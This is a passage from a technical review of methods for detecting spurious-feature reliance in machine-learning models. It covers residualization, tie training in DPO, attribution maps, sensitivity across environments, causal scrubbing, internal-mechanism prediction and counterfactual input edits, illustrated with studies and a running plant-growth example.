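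The correction didn't remove all the information about the nuisance features. Spangher and colleagues tested this with *probes*, small models trained to predict those features from the corrected score. A linear probe recovered nothing in any of the thirteen tasks, as expected after a linear correction. In seven tasks, however, a nonlinear probe recovered some information, which accounted for 2–11% of the variance of the corrected score. For example, if a model gives higher scores to medium-length stories than to both short and long ones, subtracting a straight-line fit doesn't remove that pattern.

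The remainder had little effect on performance, since removing it as well lowered the AUC by at most 0.021. The problem was far greater when they tried to erase a concept from a network's internal state, which contains 4,096 numbers instead of a single score. After the erasure, a linear probe could not detect the concept, but a nonlinear probe still detected it with an AUC of 0.96.

The correction can also remove too much. A longer story may be better because it is longer, and a linear regression can't separate that effect from a spurious preference for length. Some of the drop is noise from estimating so many coefficients. When Spangher and colleagues shuffled the nuisance features among the texts, so that the features contained no information, the same procedure still produced 4–26% of the drop in ten tasks and 42–73% in the other three. The researchers treat the corrected figures as lower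 bounds.

Subtracting a linear correction sometimes makes a nuisance feature easier to recover. *When Residualization Helps an Audit* (2026) found this with scores on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. It used a flexible probe to recover, from the score alone, what an artifact in the data would predict. The probe's AUC rose from 0.58 before the correction to 0.83 after it.

This probably happened because nearly all the original scores were close to 0 or 1. A score of 0 reveals little about the artifact. But suppose the regression predicts 0.7 from the artifact for one pair and 0.2 for another. Subtracting these predictions leaves about −0.7 or 0.3 for the first pair and about −0.2 or 0.8 for the second. A reader who sees −0.7 can infer that the prediction was 0.7, so the corrected score now contains the artifact's value almost exactly. The problem didn't appear in question-answering tasks,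 where the scores were more spread out. One solution is to rank each case among others with a similar artifact value and use the rank as the score, although this loses the original scale.

### Why more preference data does not help

Changing the training could prevent the bias, but collecting more data of the same kind does not. Moya and colleagues prove this for a simplified version of *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. They assume that the score is a weighted sum of fixed features and that training changes it only slightly.

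Consider one causal feature, quality, and one spurious feature, length. For each pair, let Δc and Δs be the preferred answer's quality and length minus those of the rejected one. Their averages are μ_c and μ_s. Let M_cc, M_ss and M_cs be the averages of Δc², Δs² and ΔcΔs. With unlimited data, the result in the paper then gives length a weight of

θ_s = (2/β) (M_cc μ_s − M_cs μ_c) / (M_cc M_ss − M_cs²),

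where β is a constant that controls how far training moves the model from its starting point. Everything on the right describes the population the pairs come from. A larger sample estimates these quantities more precisely but doesn't change them.

For example, if μ_c = 0.5, μ_s = 0.4, M_cc = M_ss = 1 and M_cs = 0.5, the weight on length is 0.15/0.75 = 0.2 and the weight on quality is 0.4, both in units of 2/β.

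Moya and colleagues conclude that the weight on length is generally not zero if preferred answers are longer on average or if length is correlated with quality. But the weight is zero when μ_s/μ_c = M_cs/M_cc, which in the example means μ_s = 0.25. This happens when length depends linearly on quality and preferred answers are longer only by the amount their higher quality predicts. The grower's correct model gives pot numbers no weight for the same reason. A bias arises if raters like length for its own sake, or if the model measures quality imperfectly, as with the poor gauge.

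A residual plot on ordinary pairs does not reveal the bias, because the model uses length as a feature and training removes any overall slope of the residuals against length.

*Tie training* adds pairs of equally good answers and randomly labels one answer in each pair as preferred. Since the answers in a pair don't differ in quality, these ties penalize any reliance on length. If developers add as many ties as there are ordinary pairs, with equally large differences in length, the effect in the formula is the same as doubling M_ss. The weight on length falls from 0.2 to 0.09, and the weight on quality rises from 0.4 to 0.46.

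Moya and colleagues also tested the method outside the simplified theory. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a small language model to recommend hotels. Price, location, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better. In training, irrelevant details such as lobby size had a correlation of 0.99 with the hotel's value. The table shows the model's accuracy when this correlation stayed the same, disappeared or reversed. For the last two rows, they kept all the ordinary pairs and added 30% ties.

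| Training data | Same correlation | No correlation | Reversed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With ties that differ little in irrelevant details | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With ties that differ greatly in irrelevant details | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The models trained with ties had more data in total, but this doesn't explain the difference between the last two rows. In another experiment with a small neural network, accuracy under a reversed correlation stayed at about 25% as the number of ordinary pairs rose from 2,000 to 128,000. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy reached about 70%. Both experiments used invented data, so it is uncertain how well the method would work on the biases of a large commercial model.

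Later work has tried to use ties more efficiently. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) assumes that developers can train on only a limited number of ties, and selects them by their estimated influence on the model's reliance on spurious features. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) always marks the answer with the less favoured style as preferred, instead of labelling ties at random, and weights these pairs so that the average difference in style is zero at the start of training.

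This cancels the effect of μ_s but not of M_cs. With μ_s = 0, the formula above gives length a negative weight when length and quality are positively correlated, so a model trained for too long could learn to penalize long answers. *Style-Debiased DPO* relies on short training to avoid such effects.

Ties, or pairs of equally good answers, could also be useful for auditing because their scores differ only through spurious features. In the simplified model, plotting the difference in score against the difference in length gives a straight line whose slope is the weight on length. An auditor could read this weight directly from the plot, which isn't possible with a plot of ordinary pairs.

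Both uses depend on someone recognizing a tie. In the comments on *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a reader points out that people can judge only whether two answers look equally good. Careful judges can correct hasty judges' mistakes, but not their own. If even careful judges prefer long answers, then when a long answer and a short one seem equally good to them, the short one is actually better. Training on such pairs would preserve the judges' preference for length, and a plot based on them would be flat for a model with the same preference.

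## Comparison with attribution, internal analysis and intervention

Residual plots show a model's errors, whereas attribution, internal analysis and intervention are used to examine the model itself. Some of these work without measured outcomes, but each has its own requirements.

| Method | What it needs | What it detects | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual plot | Outcomes and a measured cause | Errors that vary with the cause | Flat for a well-trained model, whichever features it uses |
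| Attribution | The model, and often its gradients | Inputs that affect a prediction | Highlights signals the model ignores, and a person has to recognize the important ones |
| Sensitivity across environments | At least three environments | Features whose influence varies | Flags causes whose distribution shifts |
| Internal analysis | The network's activations, and usually a hypothesis | How the network computes its output | Errors can cancel, and mechanisms can behave differently on new data |
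| Changing the input | A way to change one feature alone | Whether the model uses that feature | The change affects something else or produces an unrealistic input |

### Attribution

*Attribution methods* score how much each input contributed to a prediction. The simplest uses the gradient, which measures how much the prediction changes when an input changes slightly. For the model that predicts growth from dose and shelf position, f = (C + S)/2, both gradients are 0.5. An analyst can see from this that the model uses shelf position, even though its residual plot is flat. The gradient doesn't show that shelf position is spurious, but anyone who knows what the column means can work that out.

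Images are harder because the inputs are pixels. The method highlights those with the highest scores, and a person has to recognize what they represent. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested how well this works by planting signals in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. The signals were a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background, and each appeared in only one class during training.

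To confirm that a model had learned a signal, they added the signal to images the model had assigned to other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the signal's class. They called a model spurious if the prediction switched more than 85% of the time, and normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every signal.

They then compared each attribution map with an ideal map that highlights only the planted signal. On their similarity scale, two random images score close to 0 and identical images score 1. The table shows the results for dog photographs that contain the tag.

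| Attribution method | Model relies on the tag | Model ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad (averages the gradient over noisy copies) | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients (adds up gradients between a blank image and the real one) | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation (keeps only positive signals) | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag almost as strongly when the model didn't rely on it as when it did, and the plain gradient highlighted it more strongly when the model didn't. The difference was larger for the hand X-rays, where the scores were 0.65–0.81 for models that relied on the tag and 0.46–0.61 for models that didn't. *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* (2025) tests for the same error by adding features only to the test data. The model can't have learned to use these features, so an explanation that attributes a prediction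 to them must be wrong.

Someone who doesn't know about the tag may look only at images without it. For hand X-rays without the tag, the maps from spurious and normal models had a similarity of 0.35–0.39 for three of the methods and 0.75 for guided backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert anyone to the problem. On their scale, scores below 0.4 indicate only weak similarity, so most of the maps differed between the models. But an auditor usually has no normal model to compare against. The methods also did poorly at detecting reliance on the blurred background, even when the researchers tested for it directly.

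In a separate experiment, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model. The median rating of a spurious model was 4 without explanations, and 3 among people who saw one of three kinds of explanation but were not warned about spurious signals. The only group with a median of 2 was warned and used *concept activation*, which measures how much a model depends on a concept that the user defines in advance. That group also rated the normal model only 3, so its members may have become more suspicious of models in general.

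*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a similar experiment in which every training image of a car had a small white square in the corner. On test images with the square, the most highlighted point fell on it 96% of the time for a gradient map and 100% of the time for Grad-CAM, which locates important regions using one of the network's later layers. On images without the square, the most highlighted point still fell in that corner 56% of the time for the gradient map and 92% for Grad-CAM. The textbook warns that this helps only someone who knows to check.

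Grad-CAM did worse in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025). A model that had learned to associate a patch with sheep often mistook sheep without the patch for cows, and Grad-CAM couldn't show why because the patch was missing from the test image. Grad-CAM may have done better in the textbook's experiment because the square was always in the same corner. The 2025 study instead traces predictions back to pixels in the training images, where the patch is visible, and this method assigned the patch more importance the more the model relied on it.

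Attribution methods often disagree about the same input, as *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) notes for text classifiers. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) criticizes the usual practice of inspecting images one at a time without a statistical test. It proposes dividing the images into blocks, ranking the blocks by importance over the whole dataset, and testing whether the rankings differ between models.

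### Sensitivity across environments

An analyst with data from several hospitals or seasons can look for features whose influence changes between them. Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues (2026), in *From Training to Deployment*, propose the *Normalised Sensitivity Ratio* (NSR), which does this for a model that someone has already trained:

1. Choose one environment as the reference.
2. In each other environment, replace the feature's values with random values from the reference environment, leaving the other features unchanged. Record the average absolute change in the prediction.
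3. Divide the variance of these averages across environments by the square of their mean.

A score of zero means that replacing the feature has the same average effect in every environment. Vlontzos and colleagues prove that if the model and the relations between variables are linear, causal features score exactly zero and spurious features score above zero. They also assume that the model gives every feature some weight, that the causal features have the same distribution in every environment, and that the averages of the spurious features shift. There must be at least three environments, and those other than the reference must not all be equally far from it.

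Suppose the grower has three benches, and the rescaled pot numbers on the second and third are 1 and 2 units higher on average than on the first. With the first bench as the reference, pot number has an NSR of 0.039 and dose has an NSR of zero, as the theorem predicts. If instead the numbering is the same on every bench and the average dose is 1 and 2 units higher on the second and third, dose has an NSR of 0.040, so the method classifies the true cause as spurious. Vlontzos and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which is serious because hospitals and seasons often differ in the causes themselves, such as the age of the patients.

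The NSR also reveals less about the model than its name suggests. In a linear model, replacing a feature changes the prediction by the size of the feature's weight times the distance between the old and new values. The squared weight appears in both the variance and the squared mean, so it cancels. Vlontzos and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the method can detect spurious features with small weights. But it also means that an analyst could calculate the score from the inputs alone, and that a linear model that barely uses pot numbers gets the same score for them as one that uses only pot numbers.

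The NSR calculation doesn't use outcomes, so it can miss a change in the spurious relation. If the new employee reverses the numbers on one bench, the numbers have the same distribution as before, so pot number has an NSR of zero in the linear model. The theorem doesn't cover this change, but a residual plot for the reversed bench would have a slope of 1.96.

In simulations that met the conditions, the method separated causal from spurious features perfectly. It did no better than guessing with shifts of 0, 1 and −1, because the second and third environments were equally far from the first. Changing −1 to −0.4 restored perfect separation. Small shifts are hard to detect because halving an already small shift divides the score by about 16.

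The evidence from real data is weak. Vlontzos and colleagues used domain knowledge to classify eight of the twelve features in a bicycle-hire dataset as causal. On average, 75% of the seven features that the best versions of the method ranked as most causal were among those eight, compared with 67% for seven features chosen at random. For data on wine quality, the best result was 57%, compared with 55% at random. The bicycle data also violated one of the theorem's conditions, because temperature was classified as causal and its average differed by 6–9 °C between environments.

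### Swapping a network's activations

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn tested their account of the grid network with *causal scrubbing*, a method from the AI safety organization Redwood Research. As a simpler example, suppose the hypothesis is that one part of a network encodes only whether a plant's dose is above average. Then, for a plant with an above-average dose, replacing that part's activations (its internal values) with those from another such plant shouldn't matter. The method makes all the swaps that the hypothesis allows and measures the average loss, which is usually the prediction error. If the loss rises substantially, the hypothesis is wrong or incomplete.

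An unchanged loss doesn't prove the hypothesis, because two different functions can have the same average error. In a discussion of the method, a reader gave an example with a network that has learned y = sin x. Suppose the tester uses an unusual set of cases in which the outcome is always 0, and the swaps turn the network's output into cos x. Over a full cycle, sin²x and cos²x both average 1/2, so the mean squared error stays the same and the hypothesis passes. But the average squared difference between the two outputs is

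E[(sin x − cos x)²] = 1/2 + 1/2 − 2E[sin x cos x] = 1,

which is twice the loss. The reader suggested also comparing the outputs before and after the swaps.

The method's developers replied that the tester in this example had chosen the wrong measure. To explain why the network approximates a sine, the tester should measure the distance between its output and sin x. Measuring the error on cases where the outcome is 0 can only help explain why the network does as badly as it does, and a cosine does equally badly.

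They also argued that matching outputs is not enough. Suppose two components of a network each compute sin x and a third computes −sin x. A hypothesis that includes only one of the first two reproduces the output exactly but misses the pair that cancels. Requiring identical outputs would also force the hypothesis to explain random noise in the network's behaviour.

A residual plot would distinguish the sine from the cosine, because the residuals would follow −sin x for the sine and −cos x for the cosine. It couldn't reveal the three components.

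*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* gives another example of errors that cancel. A program adds up a list of numbers, the last of which is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and then mistakenly adds 2, so its error is always 2. To test the false hypothesis that the program ignores the last number, causal scrubbing replaces that number at random. The error becomes 0 in a quarter of cases, 4 in another quarter and 2 in the rest, so the average is still 2. The post recommends looking at the loss for individual cases, where this change would be obvious.

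It also warns that two mechanisms can give the same outputs on the test data but different outputs elsewhere. A hypothesis that passes may therefore poorly predict what the network will do after a distribution shift.

### Predicting behaviour from internal patterns

Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024) found in *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation* that researchers can predict how small transformers behave on unfamiliar data just by observing their internal patterns. In a larger study, *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), Li, Kaufmann and colleagues trained 270 transformers to classify strings of parentheses. Two rules fitted the training data. One accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and the other also requires proper nesting.

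Every model reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out data, so residual plots could not have shown which rule it had learned. The researchers then tested the models on strings with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but incorrect nesting, such as ")(". Some models accepted these strings and others rejected them. A few classified them by the first symbol alone, a shortcut they did not use on familiar data.

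A model's attention on familiar strings often predicted which rule the model would follow. In some models, an attention head distinguished positions by whether the string up to that point contained more closing than opening parentheses. These models usually followed the nesting rule.

However, the heads didn't always help implement that rule. When Li and colleagues forced the heads to spread their attention evenly, models with one type of head became worse at rejecting badly nested strings, while models with another type became better. The second type predicted the nesting rule even though it interfered with that rule. The same change reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, so testing only on familiar data would have made attention seem unimportant.

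This kind of prediction requires many similar models whose behaviour after the shift is already known, which an auditor with a single commercial model doesn't have. Li and colleagues also caution that useful patterns may be harder to find in larger models and less artificial tasks.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, instead predicted whether a single language model's individual answers were correct. In one of their tasks, the model has to say whether an item's price falls within a given range. Their *counterfactual simulation* uses parts of the network that earlier research had linked to such tasks:

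1. Collect questions that the model answers correctly.
2. Take the relevant activations from a new question and insert them into the model as it processes each of these questions.
3. Check how often the output changes as it should if the model were using its usual mechanism.

In counterfactual simulation, the answer to a new question is more likely to be correct if the output usually changes as expected. The method was best in eight of ten tests with shifted data, and its average AUC was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. When the researchers changed the currency symbol in the price task, the method had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.63 for the model's own confidence. Confidence was better in some cases. For example, when they lengthened the prompts in a test of whether a model follows instructions, confidence had an AUC of 0.93, compared with 0.86 for counterfactual simulation.

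Huang and colleagues conclude that the most reliable predictors are features that help cause the answer. This is compatible with the results on parentheses, because a pattern that distinguishes between models need not be the best predictor of a given model's mistakes. Both approaches can predict a failure without identifying the spurious feature that caused it.

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) describes a way to remove a spurious feature from a network by breaking the activations into simpler features that people can interpret, then disabling those that seem irrelevant to the task. The paper demonstrates the method on a classifier trained to predict people's professions from data in which gender predicted profession perfectly. Residuals from such data can't show whether the classifier uses gender or profession, just as the grower's plot would be flat if pot numbers matched doses exactly.

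However, *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) reports that sparse autoencoders, the usual tool for finding such features, often fail on data from a new distribution. Whoever chooses which features to disable must also know which are irrelevant, so the method still depends on knowledge of the subject.

### Changing one feature at a time

The most direct way to find out whether a model uses a feature is to change only that feature. Suppose the grower's models receive a photograph of each pot, showing the poor gauge and the painted pot number. One model uses the gauge and the other uses the number. The gauge and the number track the dose with the same amount of error, so the two models' residual plots look the same.

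Now the grower repaints the numbers at random and photographs the pots again, leaving the plants, doses and gauges unchanged. If G is the gauge reading, S the old number and S′ the new one, the residual changes by

R′ − R = −[f(G, S′) − f(G, S)].

Repainting a pot doesn't affect the plant, so growth cancels out and the grower only needs to compare the predictions from before and after. The model that uses the gauge makes the same predictions as before, while the other model's predictions change by 0.96 for each unit of change in the number. The same test works for the model that uses dose and shelf position.

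Adebayo and colleagues used this kind of test when they added a tag to an image to confirm that a model had learned the tag. An analyst who already suspects a particular signal and can add or remove it does not need an attribution map.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the process for text. It uses MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A language model suggests superficial patterns, such as a negation in the second sentence, and writes short code to detect each one. The system checks which patterns correlate with a label, then rewrites examples to remove a pattern without changing the correct label. If the classifier then gives the associated label a lower probability, it was using the pattern.

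Two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, used nine and six, respectively, of ten patterns that correlated with the labels. Neither model used a pattern that combined "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, although this pattern raised the odds of its associated label tenfold. A strong correlation in the data therefore does not prove that a model relies on it.

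Using the confirmed patterns to correct BERT's training raised its accuracy from about 52% to 65% on a test set where word overlap is misleading. This is some evidence that the test finds features that matter when the data shifts. On film reviews, the system tested 13 words and phrases that predicted sentiment and confirmed none as shortcuts. Ravuru and Srivastava had expected this, because words of praise or criticism are what the task is supposed to measure.

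The system can only test patterns that someone can express as code, which excludes many differences in topic and style. Rewriting a sentence can also change its length or tone. When several patterns occurred together, the system removed them all at once, so the measured effect is an upper limit on what each contributes. In a sample of 100 rewritten examples, 94 still had the correct label.

An analyst who does not suspect a particular variable can use a *counterfactual explainer*, which searches for a small, meaningful change that reverses the model's decision. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) gives the example of a smile classifier. To change the prediction from "not smiling" to "smiling", the explainer leaves the mouth unchanged and makes a watermark more visible. This suggests that the classifier may be using the watermark.

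### When the input can't be changed

Changing a feature can produce an input unlike any the model has seen. In the grower's data, the gap between pot number and dose has a standard deviation of 0.2. Giving pot number 2 to a plant with a dose of −2 makes the gap 4, which is 20 standard deviations. A linear model responds to a change in pot number the same way everywhere, but a neural network's response to such an unusual combination may reveal little about how it normally works. Changing the pot number by 0.2 or 0.4 would be a more realistic test. The NSR can have the same problem, because it replaces one feature without adjusting the others.

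Some interventions are impossible. A hospital can't retake last year's X-rays on a different scanner, and a scanner can affect the whole image in ways that are difficult to imitate. Cosmologists can't experiment on the universe at all. Cruz-Martinez, Cuesta-Lazaro and colleagues (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, review how physicists look for errors in their models under these conditions. They argue that no single diagnostic can confirm that a model is correct, because a model can reproduce all the observed data through the wrong mechanism. They therefore recommend combining three kinds of test.

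*Goodness-of-fit tests* compare the model's output with the observed data, as a residual plot does. *Data splitting* checks whether the model works in a different physical setting. For example, cosmologists fit a model to radiation from about 380,000 years after the Big Bang and use it to predict how fast the universe is expanding now. The prediction disagrees with direct measurements, but physicists still debate whether new physics or measurement error is the cause.

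*Closure tests* check whether a method can recover a known law from data generated with that law. An auditor could run a similar test by planting a spurious feature in a copy of the training data, retraining the model and checking whether the planned diagnostics detect it.

Cruz-Martinez and colleagues also warn that analysts may be biased when they decide which test results to act on. They describe a common safeguard in physics, in which researchers hide the final result from themselves until they have finished revising the model.
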